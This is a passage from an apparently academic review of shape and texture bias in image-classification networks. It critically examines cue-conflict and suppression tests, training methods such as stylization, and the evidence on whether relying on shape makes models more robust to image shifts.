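Kim and colleagues acknowledge that contour drawings may not capture an object's three-dimensional form or how it changes with viewpoint. They also say that the textures may still convey some shape, and that the test needs more classes.

The choice of classes is a more serious concern. Kim and colleagues picked classes that people recognise mainly by shape or mainly by texture, and that networks can also recognise from that cue alone. This is sensible, since a contour drawing of a strawberry or a patch of metal from a car gives a network little information. But the shape and texture scores then come from different objects. A network that recognises hourglasses by shape and honeycombs by texture has used the most informative cue in each case, and its balanced score does not predict how it would classify a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 can therefore have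 a preference of 0.50 on one test and 0.77 on the other without contradiction.

The evidence that REFINED-BIAS is the better test also depends on the choice of classes. Kim and colleagues expected four types of training, including training on stylized images, to increase shape preference, and they expected adversarial training to have no effect. REFINED-BIAS gave all five expected results, while the cue-conflict images gave only one, an increase after training on images with distorted textures. When they repeated the analysis with less distinctive classes, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training had a significant effect.

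Kim and colleagues take this as proof that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. It could equally mean that the expected effects occur only in such classes, in which case choosing those classes biases the test towards their conclusion. Repeating the analysis without manually inspecting the images gave similar results, but it used the same 20 classes, so it does not address this problem. Agreement with expectations is also weak support for a test when the expectations are uncertain.

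The claim about balanced use depends more on this choice of classes than the human agreement figures and the objections to the old images do. A stronger test would draw classes at random from ImageNet and make both a shape image and a texture image for each. Many of the images would be hard to recognise, but comparing the network's sensitivity to shape and texture within the same class would show which cue it can use for that object.

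## Removing texture and measuring the loss of accuracy

Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree. In ordinary photographs the two agree, since a cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. A network that follows texture when the cues conflict may therefore still classify ordinary photographs correctly without it. Burgert and colleagues tested this by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary images and measuring how much accuracy remained.

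### Preferring a cue and needing it

A network can favour texture over shape without needing texture to classify an image. For example, a network that can recognise a cat by either its fur or its outline might classify every cat with elephant skin as an elephant, which gives it a shape bias of 0%. It would still recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph with the fur smoothed away, because the outline is enough. Another network might classify by outline whenever outline and texture conflict, but still need fur to tell a cat from a small dog.

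Burgert and colleagues call a network's need for a cue *reliance*. They point out that when cues conflict, a network can follow one because it is more conspicuous, even if the network could do without that cue.

In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large CLIP transformer with a shape bias of 60%. Blurring the test images, with no retraining, raised the shape bias to 96%, the same as for people. Accuracy on 17 sets of altered images fell only from 78% to 72%. The network often used fine detail when it was present, but kept most of its accuracy without it. Some of those sets, such as silhouettes, have little texture to remove, so accuracy could fall further on ordinary photographs.

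### Weakening one cue at a time

To weaken texture, Burgert and colleagues mainly used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Writing I(p) for the colour at position p, the weight of a neighbour q is

w(p, q) = exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s² − ‖I(p) − I(q)‖² / 2σ_c²)

The filter gives the most weight to nearby pixels of similar colour. Neighbouring hairs in a coat differ little, so they blend together, while a dark ear stays distinct from a pale sky. In the main experiment, the filter covered an area 12 pixels wide, with the distance setting σ_s at 75 and the colour setting σ_c at 170. Distance hardly affects the weights over so small an area. Each colour channel runs only from 0 to 255, but a neighbour whose colour differs by 170 still gets 61% of the full weight, so weak edges fade along with the texture.

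Gaussian blur, their alternative, weights neighbours by distance alone and softens all edges.

Patch shuffling disrupts shape by cutting the image into a grid and rearranging the patches. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a whole face or wheel, so shuffling them mainly disrupts the global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up the parts. A variant rotates each patch in place, so that contours no longer meet at the borders.

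For colour, they converted images to greyscale or swapped the red, green and blue channels, which can turn a strawberry blue.

### Checking what each operation removed

Four measures compare the altered image with the original:

- *Local variance* is how much brightness varies within small windows, 11 pixels wide.
- *High-frequency energy* is the share of the image's energy in fine patterns. At the setting used, this means patterns that repeat at least every 20 pixels or so.
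- *Edge similarity* compares maps of the edges in the two images.
- *Gradient correlation* compares the changes in brightness at matching positions.

The texture score averages local variance and high-frequency energy, and the shape score averages the two edge measures. These are the results for 800 ImageNet photographs, as percentages of the original value:

| Operation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Texture score | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation | Shape score |
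|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 55 | 49 | 52 | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Gaussian blur | 39 | 31 | 35 | 74 | 58 | 66 |
| Box blur (plain average) | 24 | 15 | 19 | 44 | 29 | 36 |
| Shuffled patches, 6 × 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Rotated patches, 6 × 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 25 | 29 |

The bilateral filter removes about half of the texture and keeps 80% of the shape score. Box blur removes more texture but also most of the shape, so a drop in accuracy could come from the loss of either one.

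The perfect texture scores for shuffled patches are limited evidence that shuffling preserves texture. Both texture measures are capped at 100%, so they cannot detect any fine detail that the new patch borders add. They also measure only fine patterns, so they would not detect damage to a coarse texture such as large bricks.

### Twenty people and twelve networks

The test used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, so the images are easier than average. Twenty people saw each photograph once, for 200 milliseconds, in one of five versions: unaltered, or with texture, global shape, local shape or colour suppressed. They could also answer "not clear". The researchers added up each network's probabilities for all ImageNet classes belonging to a category and counted an answer as correct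 only if the total exceeded 50%.

The table gives accuracy on altered images as a percentage of accuracy on unaltered ones, for people and six of the twelve networks. The plain ResNet-50 trained for 100 passes through ImageNet with only random crops and mirror images. The modern recipe uses 600 passes and alters the training images in many more ways.

| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Colour suppressed |
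|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, plain | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93 | 95 | 65 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 92 | 93 | 64 | 98 |
| CLIP transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

The 50% rule makes the plain ResNet-50 look somewhat worse than it is. When the top category counts as the answer regardless of its probability, the model keeps 36% with local shape disrupted and 84% with texture suppressed, and the order of the cues stays the same.

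These results weaken at least the broad claim that such networks are texture-biased. In cue-conflict tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 follows texture in nearly four out of five answers that match either cue. Yet it loses only a fifth of its accuracy when half of the texture is smoothed away, about as much as when large patches are shuffled and far less than when small ones are. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the apparent texture bias may have been a reliance on local shape, because the textures in cue-conflict images contain small contours.

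The claim in their title that the networks "are not biased towards texture" is stronger than this experiment can support. The experiment includes no images whose shape and texture conflict, so it cannot show what a network does with such images. The results also show a clear difference between people and networks, since people lose 2% of their accuracy after smoothing and the plain ResNet-50 loses 20%.

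How much a network relies on texture also depends on how finely it has to distinguish the classes. On ImageNet-1K with all 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 with standard training kept on average only 62% of its accuracy in each class after texture suppression, and 24% after local shape suppression. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. The network relied unusually little on local shape for classes such as zebras, corn and stone walls, and unusually heavily on texture for classes such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a dog with a wavy coat.

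### What else the operations change

The bilateral filter leaves half of the texture, while shuffling leaves only 18% of the shape score. The 80% is therefore the plain ResNet-50's accuracy with texture weakened but still present. A network that needs only a little texture could pass this test but fail if all texture were removed. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces a cue without eliminating it.

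Shuffling also adds straight edges where unrelated patches meet. With a 6 × 6 grid, about 40% of all pixels lie within five pixels of such a seam. To measure the effect, the researchers copied the seams from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled original. These are the results for an 8 × 8 grid, again as percentages of the original accuracy:

| Network | Seams only | Full shuffling |
|---|---|---|
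| ResNet-50, plain | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91 | 35 |

The seams alone lowered the plain ResNet-50's accuracy by about half as much as full shuffling did. The share was two thirds for the ResNet trained with the modern recipe and about one seventh for ConvNeXtV2. Burgert and colleagues are right that the seams cannot explain the whole loss, but the seams could explain a large part of it for both ResNets. The copied seams also interrupt some real contours, so their effect is not purely artificial.

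Small patches may damage texture too. A row of bottles counts as a texture under the definition used here, and 37-pixel patches could cut every bottle in half. Lack of information within the patches is probably not the main problem, though, because BagNet-33 does fairly well on ordinary ImageNet photographs using only 33-pixel patches and ignoring their arrangement. The plain ResNet-50 must either depend on patterns that cross the patch borders, some of which could be coarse textures, or be confused by the seams.

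The modern networks may also have an unfair advantage because they trained on similar distortions. A common training method called CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, which creates the same kind of artificial edge. According to Burgert and colleagues' list of training settings, eight of the twelve networks used CutMix, and these kept 44% to 76% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 22% to 42% for the other four. The networks differ in many other ways, and the researchers had to piece the settings together from papers, code and model descriptions. Still, the modern training recipe may have done more to make ResNet-50 tolerant of pasted rectangles than to reduce its need for local shape.

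### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that smoothing and shuffling may remove different amounts of useful information. The edge measures cannot determine whether they do, because these measures depend on exact alignment. Moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers their scores, although the object is just as easy to recognise.

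Their alternative is the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an operation makes it to tell the categories apart:

1. A fixed formula, with no neural network, describes each image by its patterns at several scales and positions.
2. A statistical method finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images.
3. The separation J is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories.
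4. The index is SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original.

If an operation lowers J from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur and smooth image warping at many strengths, then compared results with similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

The reversal may come more from the choice of operations than from the matching. Warping bends contours but leaves no seams, and it is much gentler than shuffling. Before any matching, at one typical setting, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, and four of the five networks lost more accuracy to blur. Blur also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter does. In Jiang and colleagues' own check, blur lowered gradient correlation to 57%, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may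 come from weaker contours.

The index uses up to 512 components to separate 800 images and then measures the original separation on those same images, which probably makes the categories look more distinct than they are. Because the description includes positions, a harmless sideways shift might also raise the SDI. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but they say their conclusion depends on the operations, networks, images and features they chose.

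*The Shape of Events* tested several networks on images with shuffled and rotated patches. One was a ResNet-34 trained partly on stylized images. It had twice the shape bias of an ordinary network (43% compared with 21%), but its accuracy fell in much the same way as the patches got smaller. Another ResNet-34 learned partly by imitating a model trained on data from an event camera, which records changes in brightness and so mainly captures edges. Its shape bias was 38%, slightly lower than the stylized network's, but shuffling reduced its accuracy more than the ordinary network's. A network with a stronger preference for shape therefore does not necessarily depend more on intact shapes. This may also be why the suppression test did not show the increases in shape preference that Kim and colleagues expected from certain training methods.

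There is good evidence that an ordinary ResNet-50 needs more than texture, but whether it needs shape or texture more depends on how the tester removes each one. A more convincing comparison would remove each cue in several ways and at several strengths, using networks that were not trained on images altered in similar ways.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Suppression has one clear advantage over cue-conflict images, which is that it works for classes with no recognisable outline. Burgert and colleagues used it on five datasets of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, with a ResNet-50 trained for each. Since the number of classes varies, they rescaled the results:

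Relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

For a two-class test, where chance is 50%, a drop from 90% to 70% gives (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 50%.

Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape and lost little accuracy without colour. Medical networks were more sensitive to colour than those in the other fields, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Satellite networks lost the most accuracy from texture suppression, and they lost less from shape disruption than the networks for everyday photographs did.

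These comparisons are between fields, so they do not show that texture matters more than shape within satellite images. The same filter may also remove more useful detail from a photograph of farmland than from one of a dog, and the check with the four measures used only ImageNet photographs. Training history also affects the loss, as satellite networks pretrained on ImageNet lost up to 20% less accuracy than those trained from scratch when texture or colour was suppressed.

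A useful shift test changes something the model relies on while keeping the label correct. For everyday objects, changing the texture is a fair test, but the tester should check that small contours remain intact, because damage to them could reduce accuracy more than the new texture does. For satellite images, a new texture could change the correct label, for example from field to car park. Images of the same types of land from another season, region or sensor would be safer.

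Colour is the obvious property to vary in images of stained tissue. *Beyond Morphology* (Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi, 2026) classified tissue images from colour statistics alone, without pixel positions, and accuracy reached 89% in two-class tasks and 74% in tasks with more classes. Some of this signal is biological, because cancerous nuclei often contain more DNA and absorb more of the blue-purple dye. But laboratories also stain their samples differently, so a model may learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease. Greyscale conversion removes both kinds of information, so the resulting loss of accuracy doesn't show how much the model relied on each.

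A more targeted test changes the stain and leaves the tissue as it is. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) separates each image into the contributions of its two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, then recombines them using dye colours and strengths measured on real slides. The label stays correct because the task is to detect a genetic feature of bowel tumours, which recolouring the image cannot change.

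They tested 306 models on samples from 738 patients, using the original stain and four simulated ones. For each model they calculated the AUROC for telling tumours with the feature from those without it. The gap between a model's AUROC on its best and worst stains ranged from 0.7 to 7.9 percentage points. Models that did better on the original stain had only slightly smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.22), so a hospital cannot rely on accuracy on the original stain to find a model that will stay accurate on another laboratory's slides.

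## Whether less reliance on texture makes a model more robust

A model is robust to a shift if it stays accurate when the images change. The usual argument that relying on shape makes models more robust has three steps:

1. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.
2. Common shifts, such as noise, bad weather and changes of style, damage texture more than shape.
3. A network that relies more on shape will therefore stay more accurate under those shifts.

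The first step is only partly true. An ordinary ResNet-50 usually follows texture when the cues conflict, but it kept about four fifths of its accuracy on easy photographs when a filter smoothed away half of the texture. Whether the second step holds depends on the shift. The third is the hardest to test, because training that makes a network rely less on texture usually changes the network in other ways too.

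### Training on stylized images

To test whether relying less on texture makes a model more robust, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture does not predict the class. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. They then compared it with an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with noise, low contrast and several other distortions that neither network had seen in training. The network trained on stylized images was more accurate under every distortion except blur. It may have done worse there because it had come to rely on sharp edges.

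They also trained a network on stylized and ordinary images together, then trained it further on ordinary images alone. The table compares all four networks. Object detection means finding objects and drawing boxes around them, and higher scores are better. Corruption error is the network's error rate on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C, given as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

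| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 60.18 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59 | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.72 | 75.1 | 73.8 |

No single network has all the benefits that people attribute to shape bias. The network trained only on stylized images has a shape bias of 81%, but its corruption error is slightly higher than the ordinary network's. Training on stylized and ordinary images together gives the lowest corruption error but lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.5 points. Further training on ordinary images more than recovers that accuracy, but it reverses 4.5 points of the 7.4-point reduction in corruption error.

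The rise from 76.13% to 76.72% may also have little to do with shape. The final network started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then was trained for 45 passes through the combined images and 60 through the ordinary ones. The comparison includes no ordinary network with the same amount of extra training.

The second row also shows why "robust" needs a definition. The network trained only on stylized images is 16 points less accurate than the ordinary network on ordinary photographs, but it makes about as many errors on damaged ones. Its accuracy therefore falls by fewer points when images are damaged, but it is not more accurate than the ordinary network on those images.

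### Separating stylization from shape bias

Stylization also works as data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety but keeps their labels. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether the added variety or the shape bias caused the gain. They trained a ResNet-18 on 20 ImageNet classes with several kinds of altered image, including edge maps, which keep an object's contours but remove its texture, and equal blends of an ordinary photograph and a stylized edge map, which keep much of the original texture.

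Each network that was trained on altered images then had a second round of training that included ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary images. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy on images with the 15 kinds of damage.

| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged images |
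|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The edge-map network gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but was slightly less accurate on damaged images. The network trained on blended images was the most robust, although it gave fewer than half as many shape answers as the edge-map network. These two networks gave similar numbers of texture answers (15 and 13), but their accuracy on damaged images differed by 17 points. So neither a stronger preference for shape nor a weaker preference for texture was enough to make a network robust.

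All four networks trained on stylized images did better than the two that were not. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization helps because it is a strong form of augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

This is good evidence that raising shape bias is not enough to make a model more robust, but it does not show that shape never helps. Edge maps look very different from photographs, so a network may learn shape features from them that work poorly on damaged photographs. The main experiment is also small, although the researchers report similar findings with 200 classes and larger networks.

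### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that networks can learn to label ambiguous images by shape at least as easily as by texture. They attribute much of the networks' usual preference for texture to how people prepare the training images.

Standard training uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop that small may show an animal's fur but not its outline, so texture becomes the more reliable cue. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

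The training objective, meaning the task the network learns to solve, had a smaller effect. A network that learned without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary network. But a network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to explain the increase. Objectives still made some difference. Learning to predict how far an image had been rotated gave a shape bias of 32.3%, while another objective without labels gave only 14.4%.

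Ordinary networks also compute more shape information than they use. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the last convolutional features of a ResNet-50. The classifier identified the shape in 66% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 81%, while the network's own answers matched the shape in only about 16%. Mummadi and colleagues used stylized images to adjust only the parameters that rescale and shift an ordinary network's features. The network's shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400.

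*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues instead that the preference is rooted in network architecture, not in data or optimisation alone. Using simple, tightly controlled images, it finds that standard convolutional networks favour texture over global shape, and it attributes most apparent evidence of shape bias to local fragments of contour. The two positions are partly compatible, since training data can clearly change how a fixed architecture classifies cue-conflict images, but those classifications may depend on local contours rather than global shape. In Doshi and colleagues' tests with rearranged pictures, training on stylized images barely improved recognition of objects from the arrangement of their parts, which supports this distinction.

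Hermann and colleagues also combined several ways of raising shape bias. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above, and all figures are percentages.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| Colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 | 9.9 |
| Blur and noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
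| Larger crops | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 | 14.5 |
| More frequent alterations, longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

Shape bias and accuracy on sketches both rise overall, but at different stages. Colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, but only 6.3 of the 42.7 points gained in shape bias. This makes sense if many sketches lack the colours of the real object. From the third row to the last, shape bias rises by 26 points, accuracy on sketches rises by less than one, and ImageNet accuracy falls by nearly five.

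### Distortions that favour texture

The second step of the argument assumes that a shift preserves shape better than texture. Qiu, Kan and colleagues tested this in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2024), using 64 classes of animals, 64 classes of man-made objects, and different kinds of image damage.

They first trained networks on pictures that kept mainly shape, such as edge drawings, or mainly texture, as shuffled patches. For man-made objects, networks trained on shape were more accurate than those trained on texture, both on undamaged images (71% vs. 62%) and on damaged ones (34% vs. 19%). For animals, networks trained on texture were more accurate on both undamaged images (74% vs. 69%) and damaged ones (28% vs. 25%). A shape-based network might therefore be better suited to recognising chairs than to telling animals apart.

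Next they compared networks trained on a mix of ordinary and altered photographs. In the first pair, the altered photographs were contour pictures for one network and shuffled patches for the other. In the second pair, one network was trained with colour changes, to encourage reliance on shape, and the other with geometric changes such as rotation and shearing, to encourage reliance on texture. The table gives accuracy in percent.

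| Damage | Contour pictures | Shuffled patches | Colour changes | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 | 52.7 | 43.0 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 | 47.6 | 45.5 |
| Low contrast | 41.7 | 39.2 | 68.9 | 45.1 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 | 46.4 | 57.1 |
| Motion blur | 45.1 | 46.1 | 50.9 | 66.9 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 64.9 |
| Elastic distortion | 56.6 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
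| Average of all 15 kinds | 45.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 | 55.4 |

The networks meant to rely on shape had higher averages, but those meant to rely on texture did better under all four kinds of blur in the test and under elastic distortion, which bends the image. Their advantage under defocus blur was negligible in the first pair but nearly 11 points in the second.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that blur and elastic distortion change shape more than texture. This is plausible for elastic distortion, but Burgert and colleagues measured the effect of Gaussian blur and found that it removed more texture than shape. Qiu and colleagues also mention another explanation, that the test images resemble some training images more than others. Training with colour changes includes contrast adjustments, so it prepares a network for low contrast. Rotating or shearing a digital image usually softens it slightly, so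 training on such images may help with blur. If so, the results depend more on the particular alterations than on a general preference for shape or texture.

Using both groups of alterations gave the best average, 61.5%. Qiu and colleagues' method, STAR (Shape-Texture Adaptive Recombination), trains three classifier heads, one mainly for shape, one mainly for texture and one for both. A fourth part sets the weight of each head for each image. On blurred images, it gave the texture head the most weight.

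Average accuracy across several kinds of shift rose from 42.7% with ordinary training to 57.2% with STAR. But a version with three identical heads, all trained on the full set of alterations, reached 55.7%, so only 1.5 points of the 14.5-point gain came from separating shape and texture.

### One architecture, 48 ways of training

Comparisons between different architectures can mislead, because a better architecture may improve both shape bias and robustness without one causing the other. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training, none of which used extra images. The researchers ran every test on the same computer system with the same image preparation, since both can affect the results.

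Networks with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on newer photographs of the same classes, which is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' augmentation results. However, when they compared 16 architectures, they found that more accurate networks had a higher shape bias. The direction of the relationship therefore depends on whether the architecture or the training varies.

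Among networks without adversarial training, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylized images, but no significant correlation with accuracy on damaged or unusually difficult photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy peaked at a shape bias of about 50%, both on sketches and similar images and against adversarial attacks.

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, report a similar split, in which higher shape bias usually goes with better accuracy under changes of style but worse accuracy under noise. But in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the networks trained to use shape did better under noise. Shape bias alone evidently does not predict whether a network will do better or worse under noise.

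These correlations cannot rule out that shape helps in some circumstances. Gavrikov and Keuper note that their adversarially trained networks were very similar to one another and that their findings may not apply beyond ImageNet. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that raising shape bias improves robustness in general.

### Debiasing methods under common rules

Many training methods are said to reduce texture bias, but their papers often use different tests and different rules for choosing the final network. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2023) retested seven of them alongside ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-50 ten times with each method and kept the version from each run that was most accurate on ordinary validation images.

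The table shows five of the eight methods. The shape-texture method trains on cue-conflict images and labels each one with a mixture of its shape and texture classes. SagNet and pAdaIN change the statistics of features inside the network instead of altering the images. The figures are mean accuracies in percent over the ten runs, with standard deviations. The last column uses ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that ImageNet models confidently misclassify.

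| Training | ImageNet | Edge drawings | Renditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8 ± 0.2 | 22.6 ± 3.3 | 22.8 ± 0.4 | 2.0 ± 0.2 |
| Stylized images only | 55.9 ± 0.5 | 58.4 ± 3.1 | 25.0 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Shape-texture | 74.4 ± 0.1 | 30.8 ± 5.1 | 27.4 ± 0.4 | 2.7 ± 0.2 |
| SagNet | 74.2 ± 0.5 | 25.3 ± 2.0 | 21.8 ± 0.5 | 1.5 ± 0.2 |
| pAdaIN | 73.2 ± 0.1 | 22.3 ± 1.7 | 21.4 ± 0.3 | 1.4 ± 0.1 |

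Kalischek and colleagues ranked all eight methods on each dataset and tested whether their average ranks differed by more than chance. When they repeated the test without the datasets that resembled any method's training images, no method was significantly better than ordinary training.

That result is weak evidence that the methods are equally robust. With eight methods and at most seven datasets, two methods must differ by about four places in average rank for the difference to be significant. Ordinary training had an average rank between 5 and 6, so another method would have needed to come first or second on nearly every dataset to be significantly better. Some differences on single datasets are much too large to be chance, such as the 36-point difference on edge drawings between training on stylized images and ordinary training. Kalischek and colleagues also warn that failing to find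 a significant difference does not prove the methods equal.

In the table, training on stylized images greatly improves accuracy on edge drawings and slightly improves it on renditions, but it lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points and on ImageNet-A from 2.0% to 0.8%. The two methods that only change features inside the network make hardly any difference, and on renditions both do slightly worse than ordinary training.

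The way researchers choose the final network can also create an apparent improvement. When they picked the version that did best on the edge drawings, the ordinary network scored 32.6% instead of 22.6%, and another method, InfoDrop, scored 31.7% instead of 19.0%. A paper that used the test images to choose its own network but not its baseline could therefore report a gain of nine points for a method that was worse than ordinary training.

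### Natural photographs that fool networks

The images in ImageNet-A are often called natural adversarial examples, because they cause confident mistakes without anyone having altered them. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, report that over 90% of them contain a texture at odds with their true class. If so, texture would cause trouble in ordinary photographs as well as in laboratory images. Their method has four steps:

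1. Give the network 362,880 generated pictures of 56 kinds of texture, and count how often it assigns each texture to each ImageNet class.
2. Calculate a score, called the Texture Association Value (TAV), for each pair of texture and class.
3. For each photograph, compare the network's 1,000 class probabilities with the TAV scores of each texture, and assign the texture whose pattern is most similar.
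4. Find each class's dominant texture, which is the one that step 3 assigns most often to its ordinary photographs.

For texture i and class j, the score is

TAV_ij = PT_ij · (1 − TH_i) · PO_ij · (1 − OH_j)

PT_ij is the share of pictures of texture i that the network labels j, and PO_ij is the share of pictures labelled j that show texture i. The entropy TH_i is high when pictures of texture i receive many different labels, and the entropy OH_j is high when pictures of many different textures receive label j. A high TAV therefore means that the texture and the class are strongly associated with each other and only weakly with others, as with waffled textures and waffle irons.

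In over 90% of the ImageNet-A photographs, the assigned texture differed from the dominant texture of the true class. In up to 60% of the photographs, it also matched the dominant texture of the class the network wrongly chose.

Step 3 is a problem because it uses the network's prediction to decide what texture is in the photograph. Suppose a network labels a picture of a dragonfly "honeycomb" with 95% probability. This output resembles its output for honeycombed textures, so the method assigns the photograph that texture regardless of what caused the mistake. ImageNet-A consists of images that networks get wrong, so the assigned texture will almost never match the true class. Even choosing one of the 56 textures at random would produce a mismatch 98% of the time.

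Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against the judgements of ten graduate students. The students chose from four textures for each photograph and agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But these were ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, and networks classify most of them correctly. The check is therefore less informative about the misclassified images, where the circularity matters most.

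If conflicting textures caused most of the mistakes on ImageNet-A, a network that ignored texture should make fewer. In the BiasBed results, the network trained on stylized images did worse on ImageNet-A than the ordinary network, although its low accuracy on ordinary photographs may partly explain this. Gavrikov and Keuper found clear improvements on ImageNet-A only among strongly texture-biased networks. Texture may still cause many individual mistakes, as several heavily patterned pictures mislabelled "honeycomb" suggest. To find out how many, people would need to identify the textures without using the network's answers, then replace those textures and see whether the answers change.

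### Shifts that leave texture alone

A network that ignored texture completely could still fail when something else changed. On the real photographs in OOD-CV, a ResNet-50 lost more accuracy with unusual poses than with unusual textures. Relying less on texture would not obviously help a model recognize a car photographed from an odd angle.

In Qiu and colleagues' results, training with stylized images helped much more with changes of style than with a milder shift. It raised accuracy from 25.0% to 43.4% on sketches and from 28.9% to 38.4% on renditions, but only from 84.9% to 85.1% on the ordinary photographs of ImageNet-v2. The average gain over these three datasets is more than 9 points, almost none of it from the ordinary photographs. The comparison also favours stylization, because the paintings it takes styles from resemble some of the artworks in the test.

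Training methods from 2026 have the same problem when their evidence comes from similar shifts. Gowda and colleagues' language guidance improved accuracy on both stylized images and renditions, but both change the picture's style, so the gains do not show whether the method would help with blur, unusual poses or photographs from another camera. The network trained to imitate an event-camera model had a higher shape bias than an ordinary one but did worse on shuffled patches.

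Wolff and colleagues blurred the images given to a CLIP transformer without retraining it. Its shape bias reached the human level, but its average accuracy on altered images fell by 6 points. Blur also removes useful detail, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that relying on shape is harmful.

### What a robustness claim should report

A paper that claims a training method improves robustness should report results separately for each shift. If the method reduces reliance on texture, the tests should include style changes, noise, blur, and at least one shift that leaves texture mostly unchanged, such as a change in pose. The paper should also report accuracy on unaltered images, so readers can tell whether the model is more accurate after the shift or only lost less accuracy from a lower starting point.

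The comparison should use the same architecture, amount of training and image preparation for every method, and run each method several times. Researchers should choose the final networks, including the baseline, by the same rule, which should not use the shifted test images. They should also report any similarity between the training alterations and the test, because a network trained on paintings, for example, has an advantage on artworks whether or not it has learned to use shape.

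A claim that shape bias caused the improvement needs more evidence. Researchers should compare the method with an equally strong augmentation that leaves shape bias unchanged, and with one that raises shape bias in a different way, as Mummadi and colleagues did with edge maps. They should also report how well the network recognises shape and texture separately, as well as the ratio between them.

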